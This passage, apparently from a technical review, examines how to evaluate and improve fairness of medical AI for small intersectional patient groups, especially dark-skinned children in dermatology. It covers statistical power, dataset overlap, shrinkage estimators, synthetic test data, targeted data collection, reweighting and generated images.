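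*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses experiments on credit, income and crime data to show why a model should not be adjusted for every gap between groups. Its method reduces gaps during training but mostly ignores those that could be due to chance. In a set of 1,000 credit records, hardly any of the 31 groups had a statistically significant gap. When the researchers made the method respond to all gaps, it adjusted the model for random noise, and the predictions became about as poor as giving everyone a 50% chance of being a good borrower.

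The paper acknowledges that waiting for a statistically significant result leaves real gaps in small groups uncorrected. In one of its simulations, a true gap of 15 points was significant in about 9% of runs when the group had five relevant cases, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved, and reporting its size, measured gap, confidence interval and minimum detectable difference. Developers could then collect more data, combine the group with similar ones or adopt protections that do not depend on a significant result. If they suspect harm in a group too small to test, they can also look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how a patient's attributes could affect its output.

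The healthcare company Anterior applied a similar rule to software that helps decide whether an insurer will approve a treatment in advance. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), the company concluded that there was no meaningful disparity only if the test had at least 80% power to detect a gap of a chosen size. It called the other results inconclusive. Choosing that size requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Calculating power from the observed gap adds little, because a test that finds no significant gap will nearly always appear to have had low power.

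Anterior also checked whether the confidence interval for each gap stayed within a range it considered acceptable. Suppose that range is −10 to 10 points. An interval from −3 to 6 points would show that any gap is small enough, and one from 12 to 30 would show harm. An interval from −5 to 25 would show neither. With 30 sick patients and a sensitivity of 85%, the interval is about 26 points wide, which is too wide to fit inside the 20-point range, so a test of that size could show harm but not that the model is safe for the group.

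### When an external test is not independent

All these calculations assume that the test patients are new to the model. Developers often try to ensure this with an external test, which uses a dataset from a different source. But public skin-image datasets overlap, and Gröger and colleagues warn that many published external tests may really be internal ones.

The distances between the embeddings of the 29 datasets in SkinMap show that most of the datasets differ only modestly. Besides the overlap between Fitzpatrick17k and SkinCAP mentioned earlier, there are close matches between Derm1M and SkinCAP, and between the 2017 ISIC challenge and the hospital archive it drew on. A developer who trained a model on Derm1M and tested it on SkinCAP might believe the test was external because the datasets have different names.

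Two datasets could have similar embeddings without sharing photographs if they came from hospitals with similar patients and cameras. The test would then be fair for those hospitals, but we would learn little from it about how well the model works elsewhere. Shared photographs are a more serious problem because the model may have memorized the answers.

If a few photographs appear in both the training and test data, they can greatly change the result for a small group. Suppose a test set has 30 images of dark-skinned children, ten of which were also in the training data. If the model gets those ten right because it was trained on them, and gets 12 of the other 20 right, it will score 73% instead of 60%. The confidence interval won't show this error, because it accounts only for chance.

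The overlap may also be worse for rare groups than for a dataset as a whole. If two collections took their few pictures of a disease on dark skin from the same online atlas, all of those pictures could be duplicates, even if the collections shared few other images.

Choosing the most distinctive dataset might not help. Gröger and colleagues found that PH2 and MED-NODE were among the most distinctive, and these stand out for their controlled photography and less common kinds of lesion. A dataset can have both features without including any dark-skinned children.

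Developers can search for near-identical images and remove them before testing. In the example, this would correct the score to 60% but leave only 20 images, with a confidence interval from 39% to 78%.

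## Can results from larger groups stand in for missing test cases?

Results from larger groups can make estimates for small groups more accurate on average, but they can also hide a failure that affects only one combination of attributes. An auditor who has tested a model on 30 dark-skinned children could combine their results with those of other children and other dark-skinned patients, share results with other hospitals, or generate synthetic patients. Each method assumes that the missing patients resemble others in some way. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on hospital records, census data, speech and chatbots, and rarely on medical images.

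### How shrinkage works

Shrinkage pulls a noisy result for a small group towards a value predicted from larger groups. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give a formula that amounts to a weighted average:

combined estimate = w × measured result + (1 − w) × predicted result

w = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the variance that chance adds to the measured result, and it is larger for smaller groups. The standard deviation of the true results around their predictions is σ, which is roughly how far a typical cell's true result is from the prediction based on larger groups.

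Suppose a model is right for 21 of the 30 patients in a cell (70%), while results from larger groups predict 85% accuracy. The chance variance for 30 patients at 85% accuracy is about 0.00425, as calculated in the previous section. If σ is 3 points, σ² is 0.0009 and w is 0.175, so the combined estimate is 0.175 × 70% + 0.825 × 85% = 82.4%. If σ is 10 points, the combined estimate is 74.5%.

| Assumed σ | Weight on the 30 patients | Combined estimate | 95% interval | Patients needed for a weight of half |
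|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 17% | 82.4% | 77% to 88% | 142 |
| 10 points | 70% | 74.5% | 64% to 85% | 13 |

(Calculating the chance variance from the measured 70% instead of the predicted 85% would raise the two estimates to 83.3% and 76.2%.)

The choice of σ therefore matters a great deal. Auditors usually estimate it from the spread of the groups' results, with a correction for chance like the one Lum and colleagues used. Adu Bonsu used this kind of shrinkage in a secondary analysis of small groups of intensive care patients.

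### Predicting a cell from its attributes

The simplest prediction of a model's performance in any cell is its overall average. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) use a regression that starts with this average and adds an adjustment for each attribute value, such as being over 80 or being Hispanic. The regression can also use other facts about a group, such as how often its patients were in hospital the year before, and can add a separate adjustment for each combination of attributes.

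With so many adjustments, the regression could simply reproduce the noisy measured results. The team prevents this with a method called the lasso, which chooses the adjustments that minimise:

sum over groups of [(predicted result − measured result)² / chance variance] + λ × total size of the adjustments

The second term is a penalty that pushes small adjustments to exactly zero. If λ is zero, each group keeps its own separate result, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same result. The team picks a value in between by repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the data and checking how well the rest predicts it.

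A combination therefore gets its own adjustment only if its result differs enough from the one predicted from its attributes. Under the formula, smaller groups need a larger difference. Other things being equal, the difference must be ten times as large in a group of 30 as in a group of 300.

#### The test on hospital records

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. They trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its results on 73,988 other admissions as the truth. They then drew samples of 5,000 admissions and tried to estimate those results from each sample. They divided the patients into 32 groups by race, age and sex. In one sample, eight groups had fewer than ten patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

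The regression was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, but two older and simpler shrinkage methods did about as well. The regression's main advantages are that it provides confidence intervals and a way to test for interactions, which are effects of a combination that its separate attributes don't explain.

Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow because the lasso biases its estimates by design. The team refits the model with a penalty only on the adjustments that the lasso had set to zero. It then repeats the procedure on many artificial datasets, made by reshuffling the differences between predicted and measured results. The resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. A 20% reduction is equivalent to increasing a group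 from 30 patients to 47, which is still far fewer than an auditor would need to detect a moderate gap.

#### Can a test show whether the combination matters?

The team's goodness-of-fit test checks whether adding terms to a regression improves its fit by more than chance would. If adding interactions between race and sex does so, Black women's results differ from what race and sex predict separately.

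The clearest example comes from a speech recognition study, in which researchers examined the errors of five commercial systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 Black and white speakers. They found an interaction between race and sex when they treated every recording as independent, but when they averaged each speaker's recordings first, they found separate effects of race and sex and no interaction.

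Herlihy and colleagues stress that this result does not rule out an interaction. In the hospital data, they also detected no differences between groups in how often the model missed patients who returned to hospital, but concluded that the sample was too small to tell. They tested those data for interactions between patients' attributes and whether they returned to hospital, so the test did not show whether race, age and sex interact with one another.

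The test was also tried on simulated results with known answers. It found a real interaction of 27 points among white patients aged 40 to 59, but they were probably one of the largest groups, so this is weak evidence that it would find one in a group of six. In another simulation, it reported a strong interaction between age and race although none existed.

### Borrowing from other users of the same model

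Several hospitals may use the same model, each with only a few patients from a rare group. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for combining the hospitals' results. Each hospital shares only the average result and number of patients for each group, and an estimate of how much individual results vary, so patient records can stay private.

For a single user, SureMap works much like the regression above. It treats a group's true result as the sum of an overall effect, an effect for each attribute, and effects for combinations. It estimates the typical size of each kind of effect without setting data aside, using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that predicts an estimator's average error from the measured results and their chance variance. With several users, SureMap also estimates a typical result for each group across users and pulls each user's result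 towards it.

This second kind of borrowing could avoid part of the problem with combinations. If ten hospitals each tested a model on 30 dark-skinned children with scabies, their pooled results would come from 300 real children with that combination. The auditor would have to assume that the hospitals are similar, but not that the children's results can be predicted from their age and skin type separately. If no hospital had tested the model on such children, the method would have to use results from other groups.

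The only medical test used diabetes records and the single-user version of SureMap, which was more accurate than separate estimates, simpler shrinkage and Herlihy and colleagues' regression. For the multi-user version, the team trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then estimated its accuracy for groups in 50 other states and territories. Sharing results roughly halved the error in these estimates for a typical state and reduced it in 48 of the 50. In a speech-recognition test, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every user, though the team had created these users by dividing up one dataset.

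These figures exclude groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, because Khodak and colleagues needed a reliable true result to compare with their estimates. They found that most of the improvement came from the overall effect and the single attributes. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the single-user version slightly worse on the census data. The team warns that its estimates are biased "towards *less disparity*" and could make a model look fairer than it is.

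### Adding another model's judgements

An auditor may have many images of a group but too few with a reliable diagnosis. Kawano and colleagues' method for this situation is called prediction-powered smoothing. It adds shrinkage to prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier that uses a hand-checked sample to correct a model's predictions.

For example, suppose an auditor has 200 photographs of dark-skinned children, and a second AI model marks the tested model's diagnosis as correct in 80% of them. Dermatologists check a random 20 and mark 75% as correct, while the second model marked 85% of the same 20 as correct. The second model's figure was 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 70%. The method also adjusts how much to rely on the second model, so that an inaccurate one does little harm to the estimate. It then moves each group's corrected result towards a prediction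 based on facts about the group, such as the second model's average score for it.

The correction works only if the checked cases are a random sample, or if the auditor knows each case's chance of being selected. In one experiment, the team made poorly rated chatbot answers about twice as likely to enter the sample. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Public skin-image collections are not random samples of patients, so an auditor could apply the results only to the collection itself. The auditor would also need to know every image's group, and most skin images have no skin-type label.

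Neither of the two main tests was medical. The first estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of question, with about 27 graded answers for each type.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 8.2 points |
| Full method, using one earlier model's answers | 7.0 to 7.2 points |
| Full method, using the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly | 5.9 points |

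Shrinking the results towards a single average barely helped, which seems to contradict Herlihy and colleagues' results. This is probably because the types of question differed greatly in difficulty, which makes σ in the formula large and leaves little reason to pull their results together. Good information about each type helped more. For skin images, an auditor might similarly gain more from knowing which photographs doctors find difficult than from averaging over more patient groups.

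The second test estimated how satisfied users were with 21 chatbots in three kinds of conversation. The best version reduced the typical error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and made the intervals about half as wide for the groups with the least precise results. The team also developed a way to choose between methods using only the labelled sample. On average, its estimate of the error was 7% above the true error, while the estimate from ordinary cross-validation was four times the true error.

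Smoothing can also produce an estimate for a group with no checked cases. Kawano and colleagues say it "remains an open question" when such estimates are reliable.

### Testing on synthetic patients

Another approach is to train a generative model on the available test data, use it to create synthetic records for the small group, and test the medical model on those records. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues did this with tables of patient and financial records. The method adds no new patients, but it may still help because the generative model can learn from the whole dataset how age, symptoms and outcomes are related, and apply this to a group with few members.

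For combinations of two attributes, the average error was 11.9 points with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test data. The comparison included only groups with at least 100 people. It is unclear whether that minimum applied to the test set or to the much larger set that provided the true results. A random test of 100 people should usually be within about 4 points of the truth, so the 20-point error suggests that the minimum applied to the larger set, or that something other than chance caused the error.

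Results for single groups were uneven. In census data, the synthetic estimate was off by 17.6 points for the second-largest racial group, which made up 9% of people. The test set had about 190 people from this group, enough for an estimate from real data to be within about 3 points on average. Two other generators did worse, with errors of 16 to 38 points across the five racial groups.

The team measures uncertainty by training several generators and comparing their results. For groups of fewer than ten people, the resulting intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and the team recommends collecting more data. But even these intervals look too narrow. If a model is right for eight of ten real patients, the usual interval for its accuracy is about 45 points wide. Generators trained on the same ten patients can produce similar results and still all be wrong, because those ten may be unusual.

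#### Synthetic skin images

In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with images. They trained a generator on about 500,000 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive and used it to produce 850 melanoma images for each of 96 combinations of sex, age and skin type. They then tested three melanoma classifiers on the resulting 81,600 images and on a much smaller set of real images.

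The team concluded that the two tests showed similar patterns. Both tests agreed on which sex each classifier served better, but for skin type, the synthetic images did not identify the best or worst group for any of the three classifiers.

| Melanomas found | Best skin type, real images | Worst skin type, real images | Best skin type, synthetic images | Worst skin type, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
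| DeepGuide | II (30%) | I (13%) | III (6%) | IV (3%) |
| MelaNet | I (69%) | V (35%) | VI (70%) | IV (57%) |
| SkinLesionDensenet | III (46%) | I (31%) | VI (52%) | IV (39%) |

An auditor who used only the synthetic images would conclude that MelaNet works best on the darkest skin. The real test had few images of some skin types (the percentages for type I are consistent with as few as 16 images), so its ranking is uncertain too. But the real test cannot confirm that the synthetic images are a good substitute.

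The synthetic skin did not become steadily darker from type I to type VI. Watanabe and colleagues point out that the real images didn't either, because lighting and cameras varied. Image quality was also worst for the youngest age group, around 10, whose synthetic images differed most from real ones. This group made up only 0.35% of the training data.

The generator may never have seen a melanoma on a 10-year-old with type VI skin. To draw one, it would have to combine what it had learned about young patients, dark skin and melanoma separately. If the disease looks different when all three occur together, the 850 pictures will all be wrong in the same way, and testing on more of them will only make the wrong answer look more precise. (Using synthetic images for training is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

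### When a combination has a problem of its own

The main objection to borrowing from larger groups is that it assumes a combination behaves much like its parts, which is what an intersectional audit is supposed to check. If a model did well on children and on dark skin but failed on dark-skinned children, shrinkage would pull the estimate for dark-skinned children towards the good result predicted from the larger groups.

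The next table shows the typical error (root mean square) for a cell of 30 patients with a predicted accuracy of 85% and a σ of 3 points.

| True accuracy of the cell | Error of the separate result | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, as predicted | 6.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 82%, slightly worse | 7.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 70%, much worse | 8.4 points | 12.5 points |

Shrinkage greatly improves the estimate in the first two cases but makes it worse in the third. The separate result is better when the true accuracy is more than about 9 points below the prediction. If the cells follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, only about one in a thousand would be that far below.

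But σ can also be about 3 points when one group does much worse than the rest. In the previous section's example of 19 groups at 85% and one at 70%, the standard deviation across the groups is 3.3 points. Under the bell curve, the failing group would be almost impossible, and shrinkage would treat its poor result as mostly bad luck. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* describes a similar case in health research, with one unusual group among 384, and recommends looking for individual groups that stand out. But a small group may have too few people for even a real effect to stand out.

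With no patients in the cell, there is no data to test the prediction, so the estimate is 85%, with an interval from 79% to 91%. Testing 30 patients and measuring an accuracy of 70% changes this interval only to 77% to 88%, so almost all of the apparent precision comes from the assumption about σ.

Defenders of shrinkage reply that separate estimates are worse on average, and the evidence supports them. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* compared several methods on simulated data with 192 combinations. When samples were small, such as 26 people per combination on average, separate estimates were poor. Shrinkage did better, and so did adding up the effects of single attributes. With an average of 260 people, most methods that allowed for combinations beat this addition, so the combinations evidently had effects of their own. In the small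 samples, however, ignoring those effects gave better estimates than most other methods.

Some support also comes from clinical trials, where researchers use shrinkage to estimate how well a treatment works in different groups of patients. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), regulators have proposed these methods in guidance, and evidence from pairs of identical trials suggests that the methods can predict results better than standard estimates. Many of these analyses shrink estimates for groups defined by one attribute at a time, so they don't show how well the approach works for combinations of attributes.

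Shrinkage also reduces false alarms, and in practice the alternative may be no estimate at all. Herlihy and colleagues note that auditors often leave out small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide a failure even more completely than shrinkage does.

Both sides can be right, because some decisions need estimates that are accurate on average and others need an accurate estimate for one group. A developer deciding which of 200 groups to investigate first benefits from accuracy on average, but a clinic in Malawi deciding whether to use a model on children with scabies needs to know how well it works for them. A low average error across the other 199 groups is little help to the clinic. If the model was right for only 21 of the 30 children tested (70%), a shrunken estimate of 82% would be a poor reason to approve it there.

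A more flexible method might reduce the conflict by borrowing less when a group's own data disagree with the prediction. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) takes this approach and tests it on real school results from 78 countries, with groups ranging from two students to more than 30,000. But data from two patients would reveal little about whether their group is different, so for the smallest groups the amount of borrowing would still depend mainly on the auditor's prior assumptions.

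## What fills the gap: new images, reweighting or synthetic images?

Developers who find a missing combination can photograph more of these patients, give existing images of them more weight in training, or generate artificial images. New photographs are the most direct remedy because they show how the disease looks in patients missing from the training data. The other two methods are cheaper, but most of their published gains were measured on very few patients from the missing group. Developers can also set a model to give no answer for patients unlike those in its training data.

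### Choosing whom to photograph

One new patient can fill several gaps. Asudeh and colleagues use this in what they call the coverage enhancement problem, which is to find the smallest set of new items that brings every combination of a chosen number of attributes up to the threshold.

Suppose a collection records age group, skin type, disease and image type. Its developers want at least 30 images for every pair of values, but five pairs have only 10 each.

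| Pair with 10 images | Phone photo of a dark-skinned child with scabies | Dermoscopic picture of a fungal infection |
|---|---|---|
| Child, dark skin | fills it | – |
| Child, scabies | fills it | – |
| Dark skin, scabies | fills it | – |
| Dark skin, phone photo | fills it | – |
| Fungal infection, dermoscopy | – | fills it |

Filling each gap separately would take 5 × 20 = 100 images. The greedy method picks the combination that fills the most gaps, crosses those gaps off and repeats. Here it would pick the phone photo of a dark-skinned child with scabies and then the dermoscopic picture of a fungal infection. Twenty images of each are enough, for a total of 40. The software reports that the patients with fungal infections can have any age and skin type, so that organisers don't search for an unnecessarily specific patient.

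The software avoids checking every combination by recording which gaps each attribute value is compatible with. A picture of an adult cannot fill either of the gaps for children, so it can fill at most three. Once the software finds a combination that fills four, it can skip every combination that includes adults.

Asudeh and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. The greedy method is faster but sometimes returns a larger set than necessary. With 20 gaps, the standard guarantee is that its set is at most about 3.6 times as large as the smallest one.

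Developers also have to decide how detailed the target should be. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50 had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, but fewer than 40 specified only two values. Covering every pair therefore takes far fewer additions than covering every combination, but it can miss the patients who matter. The invented collection of 1,000 images in the section on counting had 14 images of dark-skinned children with eczema and four of dark-skinned children with scabies. Twelve more images of dark-skinned children would cover every pair, and all twelve could show eczema. Covering every combination of age, skin type and disease would take 44 images, 26 of them of dark-skinned children with scabies.

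The method also treats all patients as equally easy to find. If a dark-skinned child with scabies costs ten times as much to recruit as a light-skinned adult, an organiser should compare gaps filled per dollar.

Choosing patients who fill many gaps can skew the images of a disease. In the example, at least two thirds of the images of children with scabies would now be phone photos of dark skin, so a model could learn to associate scabies with phone photos. Adding some light-skinned children with scabies, and dark-skinned children with other diseases, would reduce this risk.

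Some gaps do more harm than others. When Asudeh and colleagues removed one group at a time from the criminal records, their model was right for 39% of women of "other" races and 59% of men of "other" races, compared with 76% of people overall. They suggest that the men did better because they were more like the people in the remaining records. People building a medical collection might start by adding patients whose disease looks least like the cases already in it.

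### What recent collections add

*DermaCon-IN* (Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes one of the largest recent attempts to photograph ordinary skin disease outside Europe and North America. The dataset contains 5,450 phone photographs of 3,002 patients, which doctors took in 2024 and 2025 at three hospitals and their affiliated clinics in the south Indian state of Karnataka. The team had no outside funding, so a collection of this size doesn't necessarily need a large grant, although this one relied on doctors' unpaid time.

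The dataset covers 245 diagnoses, far more than PASSION, which concentrates on a few common childhood diseases. But it averages only 22 images per diagnosis, and fungal infections and eczema account for many of the images. Most patients have brown rather than very dark skin. The paper says the dataset includes skin types IV to VI, but gives types III and IV as the typical range.

Patients of any age could take part, but Madarkar and colleagues describe the mix of ages only as typical of clinics in the region, so the number of dark-skinned children is unclear. Anyone can download the dataset and count them, because every image had to have complete metadata. That requirement also excluded patients with incomplete records. The team masked or cropped faces for privacy, which limits what a model can learn about diseases of the face.

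SCIN recruited members of the public through search advertisements in the United States, so it could reach people who had not seen a dermatologist. Gröger and colleagues list 5,033 images, while Madarkar and colleagues give more than 10,000. The smaller number may be a count of contributions, each with one or more images. Madarkar and colleagues say SCIN covers 419 conditions and note that these reflect American patterns of disease.

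The adverts did not fill the gap in age. In *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, contributors' reported ages start at 18, so the dataset probably has few or no children. Older people are also underrepresented, with only 12% of the contributors who gave their age being 60 or over, compared with about 30% of American adults. Two thirds of contributors were women.

Hospital archives may be a better source of images of children. *AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis with Non-Dermoscopic Images* (Bellatreccia, Calegari and colleagues, 2026) describes about 8,000 photographs of 273 children at Sant'Orsola hospital in Bologna. The photographs cover nine conditions, including scabies, chickenpox and several viral rashes. Of the 200 children whose ages were available, about 77% were five or younger.

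Dark-skinned children are rare even there, with at most four or five for any disease. But an emergency department in the same city saw about 24 children with skin of colour and scabies in 2019 alone, as described earlier. The figures are not directly comparable, because "skin of colour" includes lighter shades than the new dataset's "dark" category. Still, they suggest that a hospital could find more of these children by recruiting them deliberately.

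### Reweighting and oversampling

Reweighting multiplies a model's error on some training images by a larger number, so those images have more influence on what it learns. Oversampling shows the model those images more often, which has nearly the same effect.

Two common rules weight each image in a group of N images by 1/N or 1/√N. The next table applies both rules to a collection with 300 images of one group and three of another.

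| Rule | Weight of a rare image relative to a common one | Rare group's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 1 | 1% |
| 1/√N | 10 | 9% |
| 1/N | 100 | 50% |

The 1/N rule gives three photographs as much influence as the other 300 together, but they still show at most three patients. Suppose that one in four dark-skinned children with scabies has a rash on the scalp. There is a 42% chance that none of the three photographs shows a scalp rash, and repeating the photographs a hundred times will not add one. If all three children happened to lie on a green sheet, half of the training would reward the model for associating green sheets with scabies.

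Reweighting is more useful when a group has many varied images but is still outnumbered by a larger group. A model may then have enough information to do well on both groups but fit the larger one better at the smaller one's expense. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) lists two such methods, resampling and GroupDRO. Neither closed the gap on DDI in a test that did not use skin type to define the groups.

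DermaCon-IN also shows the limits of resampling. Madarkar and colleagues sampled images from rare classes more often during training, and their best model classified 70% of images correctly across eight broad disease classes. Its balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, was only 45%, so it still did much worse on some of the rarer classes.

### Training a separate model for each group

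A developer could train separate models for light and dark skin, so that neither has to balance accuracy across both groups. But the model for the smaller group then has fewer images to learn from. *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, *Medical Image Analysis*, 2026) found that a model trained only on dark skin did worse on dark skin than a model trained on light skin. The larger number of light-skin images outweighed the mismatch in skin colour.

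Their method, SPARE, trains a model for each group on images from all groups, and gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects its value to the target group. Two measurements determine the weight:

- **Usefulness for diagnosis:** The software finds the smallest change to an image that would change the model's diagnosis. If a tiny change is enough, the image is a borderline case, which can teach the model more about where one disease ends and another begins.
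- **Similarity to the target group:** A second model predicts each patient's group, and the software finds the smallest change that would make it assign the image to the target group. Images that it already assigns to that group count as perfectly similar.

An image gets a higher weight when the two changes are smaller, so a photograph of brown skin that closely resembles dark skin would count for more in the dark-skin model than one of very pale skin.

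On Fitzpatrick17k, the method outperformed those Xu and colleagues compared it with for both light and dark skin. On the ISIC 2019 dataset, it improved on an ordinary model for both younger and older patients. Similarity mattered more than usefulness for diagnosis, and using both worked best. Fully separate models performed best, while sharing the early layers saved computing time but reduced performance.

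The team tested skin type and age on different datasets, so the results don't show whether SPARE works for combinations of the two. Covering every combination of six skin types and five age bands would require 30 models. The second model would also have to learn to recognise each group, which is hardly possible from three images. Even then, SPARE could only draw on data from patients who resemble the missing ones, so it could not teach a model to recognise a sign that appears only in the missing group.

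The results on Fitzpatrick17k may also be less certain than they look because of the near-duplicate images and inconsistent skin-type labels described in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*.

### Changing the cut-off for each skin type

A simpler option is to leave the model alone and change how developers interpret its scores. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (Stothers et al., 2025) tried this with models that outline psoriasis, which causes scaly patches. Doctors use the area of affected skin to judge severity and choose treatment, and insurers may use it to decide whether to pay for certain drugs.

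The models give each pixel a probability of being diseased, and the pixels above a cut-off make up the outlined area. On type VI skin the probabilities were low, so the usual cut-off missed much of the disease. The team used one set of patients to choose a separate cut-off for each skin type and another set to test the cut-offs. They measured how well the model's outline matched the doctor's with the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The score is twice the area where the outlines overlap, divided by the sum of the two outlined areas.

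| Model | Type VI, shared cut-off | Type VI, own cut-off | Change for type V |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.475 | 0.590 | +0.006 |
| ResU-Net | 0.556 | 0.656 | −0.032 |
| SETR-small | 0.535 | 0.594 | −0.007 |

Only 16 of the dataset's 754 images showed type VI skin. The team's 30/30/40 split left about five of these for choosing the cut-off and about six for testing it. All three models improved on type VI, but they were tested on the same six or so images, so one or two unusual patients could explain much of the gain. Type V, with 62 images, did not clearly benefit.

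Setting a separate cut-off for each group can work with less data than retraining because it requires estimating only one number per group, whereas the U-Net model has about 31 million parameters. But a cut-off cannot help when a model's scores contain no useful information, as with DeepDerm's scores for dark skin. Stothers and colleagues acknowledge that in yes-or-no diagnosis, finding more disease in a group often brings more false alarms.

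The method also requires each patient's skin type. The team says software can now identify it with more than 95% accuracy, but SkinMap's much weaker results on outside images suggest that this accuracy may not hold on new collections.

### How generators make new patients

Most recent work on synthetic skin images uses diffusion models. During training, the software adds random noise to a real photograph, and the model predicts the noise from the noisy picture and a written description. Training reduces the average of:

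(actual noise − predicted noise)²

To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by a description such as "scabies on dark skin". Developers usually start with a model trained on a huge number of ordinary pictures and fine-tune it on medical ones.

An early study, *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022), retrained classifiers with synthetic images of seven skin conditions. These conditions were chosen partly because they had the most real images of very light or very dark skin, so the results provide little evidence about the patient groups with the fewest images.

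A generator can also combine what it learns from different collections. *DermDiff* (2025) trained one on Fitzpatrick17k, which has skin-type labels, and on 57,964 ISIC images, which have none. Most of the ISIC images show lighter skin, so the generator must learn about dark skin mainly from Fitzpatrick17k and about skin cancer mainly from ISIC. The paper used real photographs from DDI as its test set, which is a sound choice because 207 of them show dark skin.

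#### The Bologna experiments

The Bologna team made synthetic images of dark-skinned children from very few real images. Only three of the nine diseases in their collection (scabies, viral rash and maculopapular rash, which has flat and raised spots) had any images of brown or dark skin. For each of these diseases, they fine-tuned one image generator for brown skin and one for dark skin, each on 14 to 29 real images. They then added the synthetic images to the training data for a disease classifier and tested it only on real images.

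When the team added the smallest number of synthetic images, accuracy on dark skin rose from 90.2% to 91.9%. The effect on fairness, measured as the ratio of the two skin-tone groups' error rates, varied widely. A ratio of 1 means the error rates are equal, and anything below 0.8 counts as unfair.

| Disease | No synthetic images | Fewest added | Most added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scabies | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
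| Maculopapular rash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Head lice (no synthetic images made) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The ratio for scabies improved greatly, but the ratio for head lice rose and fell by similar amounts, even though the team had made no images of head lice. Some of the changes may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. *Addressing Bias and Data Scarcity in AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis*, the team's earlier paper by Bellatreccia, Zama and colleagues, suggests another explanation. The extra images may act as a regulariser, which makes a model less likely to memorise its training data. In that paper, a smaller classifier also improved on light skin. Under either explanation, the improvement would not show that the model had learned how scabies looks on dark skin.

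The larger problem is that the test reused patients from training. The team cut each photograph into many small crops and divided the crops, not the children, between training and testing. The collection had only one dark-skinned child with maculopapular rash, so the model was trained and tested on crops of the same child. In the earlier paper, before the team added any synthetic images, the smaller classifier was right for 58% of crops of maculopapular rash on darker skin and 49% on lighter skin. The team attributes the higher figure to this overlap. They tried dividing the data by child, but the results varied too much to use. Bellatreccia and colleagues say that their results should not be used to claim that the system is ready for clinics.

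#### FairGen

*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 95.9% improvement in fairness for skin images. The study used 2,150 Fitzpatrick17k photographs of five diseases, including psoriasis and two skin cancers. About 10.6% of the photographs, or roughly 228, showed dark skin, an average of about 46 per disease.

The method changes the training of a standard generator, Stable Diffusion, in three ways. It oversamples rare combinations of skin tone and disease, using versions of the 1/N and 1/√N rules that give extra weight to groups the model is still learning. It adds a training term that keeps the images for different descriptions distinct. Finally, physicians choose which of two generated images better shows the requested disease in the requested group, and further training steers the generator towards their choices.

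The team then trained a classifier on both real and synthetic images, giving more weight to skin tones where it was less accurate. For example, if it was right for 90% of one group and 60% of another, the groups' weights would be 0.8 and 1.2.

| Measure | Real images only | Standard generator | FairGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case subgroup score (higher is better) | 5.11 | 3.76 | 15.47 |
| Gap in how often the model predicts a disease | 18.22 | 25.04 | 4.51 |
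| Gap in how often it finds a disease | 7.56 | 8.19 | 2.70 |
| Relative range of accuracy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The 95.9% appears to be the average relative improvement in these four measures. The first measure tripled, which accounts for more than half of that average. The other three improved by about 60% on average, which is still a large improvement.

All four measures were worse with the standard generator's images than with no synthetic images. Adding synthetic images can therefore widen a gap, probably because a standard generator reproduces the imbalance in its training data. FairGen's classifier also reweighted the real images, so some of its gain may come from that rather than from the synthetic images.

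The test images came from real patients, but the paper does not state how many showed dark skin. If the team held back a fifth of the images, about 46 would show dark skin, or about nine for each disease. Fitzpatrick17k has no age labels, so we cannot tell from the results how well the method works for dark-skinned children. The team also tested the method on outside datasets, where it did well on some fairness measures but not all.

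### Would the disease look right on dark skin?

The main objection to synthetic images is that a generator trained mostly on light skin may show the disease as it looks on light skin and only darken the skin around it. Psoriasis, for example, is often salmon pink on light skin but greyish or violet on dark skin, as Li and colleagues note. A classifier trained on synthetic images of pink psoriasis on dark skin would learn to look for the wrong colour, and adding more of them would reinforce the error. Bellatreccia and colleagues raise the same concern about converting images of light-skinned patients into images of dark-skinned patients.

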